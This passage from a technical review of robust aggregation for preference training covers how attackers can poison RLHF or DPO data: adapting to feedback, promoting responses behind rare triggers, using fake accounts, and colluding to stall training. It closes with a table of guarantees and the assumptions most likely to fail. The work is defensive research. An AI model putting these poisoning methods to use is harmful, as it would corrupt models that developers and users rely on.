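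Continual collection also lets an attacker see what worked and adapt. The attack Farhadkhani and colleagues tested needs such feedback because it estimates the honest gradients from successive versions of the shared model. Someone who labels a fixed dataset once gets no such feedback. A chat user sees only the model's answers, which reveal less than its parameters but may be enough to check whether a targeted response has become more common.

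If users rate the model's own answers, successful poisoning can also change the data collected later. The model gives the promoted response more often, so the attacker has more chances to endorse it and honest users have more chances to reject it. The net effect depends on who sees the response. If it appears only after a rare trigger, the attacker may be almost the only person who rates it.

### Verified identities

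Limiting each contributor's influence protects against an attacker only if the attacker can't obtain extra accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019 and argue that developers should train only on cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. Signatures help developers count actual contributors rather than accounts, though they don't show that the labels are honest.

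Developers can probably meet this requirement more easily with paid annotators than with anonymous users. Strict identity checks may also discourage people from giving feedback on sensitive topics, which may already have few honest labels. A platform could verify people separately and give the training team only a stable pseudonym for each one, since aggregation only requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

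Preference datasets must then keep those pseudonyms. MultiPref records which of its 227 annotators supplied each label, so a developer can give each annotator a separate objective. UltraFeedback does not allow this because its ratings come from GPT-4 rather than a group of people. The identifier must also stay attached to every pair derived from a rating, or one person's rating can become several preferences that appear unrelated.

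### The cost of one gradient per contributor

Per-criterion methods need little memory partly because they have few criteria. A full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 100 contributors would take 1.6 terabytes. Training only adapters with 100 million parameters would reduce this to 20 gigabytes.

The rules differ in how much memory they need. For a normalised average, the developer can compute one contributor's gradient, divide it by its length, add it to a running total and discard it, so only two gradients need to be in memory at a time. MGDA needs the lengths of the 100 contributors' gradients and the 4,950 inner products between them, which can be computed without storing every gradient. A coordinate-wise median needs all 100 values for each parameter, so the developer must store the gradients or recompute them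 for one block of parameters at a time.

Including every contributor in each step also requires large batches. Ten pairs from each of 100 contributors make 1,000 pairs per step, whereas Tan and colleagues used batches of 16. A batch of 16 could include at most 16 contributors, with one pair each. Each contributor would then take part in 16% of steps, but could move a normalised average by up to 0.125 in those steps, compared with 0.02 if all 100 took part every time. The average influence is the same, but individual updates are noisier, and attackers will sometimes make up a larger share of a batch than of the whole pool.

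### Guarantees and their weakest assumptions

The table lists the main guarantees with the assumption that seems most likely to fail when a developer trains a language model on preferences.

| Guarantee | Setting where it was proved | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor moves a normalised average by at most $2/m$ | Any gradients, with fixed equal weights | Each person has one account, and the optimiser doesn't enlarge the change |
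| Fed-NGA converges despite attackers | Federated learning with smooth losses | Every honest gradient points broadly the same way as the overall gradient |
| User-level privacy limits the effect of malicious users | Federated classifiers | The model remains useful at a low enough $\varepsilon$ |
| MGDA lowers every included loss unless it stops | Smooth losses and a small step | Gradients are exact, and nobody uses the veto to stop training |
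| Capped MGDA lowers the average loss of every large enough group unless it stops | Smooth losses and a small step | Each person has one account, and colluders can't combine their caps to stop training |
| A robust average stays close to the honest average | Vectors from contributors, with a limited number of attackers | Honest contributors don't disagree too much |
| Mehestan limits one voter's effect on each item's score | Voters scoring separate items | Limiting each score also limits the effect on a model trained on all of them |
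| Pessimistic Median of MLEs limits the gain from lying | Linear rewards with known features | The policy can adjust each feature independently |
| An attacker needs a minimum number of label flips to reach a target | Log-linear DPO | The features stay fixed during training |
| The policy loses little reward if a small share of samples is corrupt | Offline RLHF with linear rewards | Honest data cover rare prompts well |
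| False data can achieve as much as false gradients | Convex personalised learning | The attacker can choose the pairs and supply unlimited labels |
| GAPO improves every criterion unless it stops | Exact gradients for each criterion | The labels within each criterion are honest, and last-layer gradients represent the whole model |
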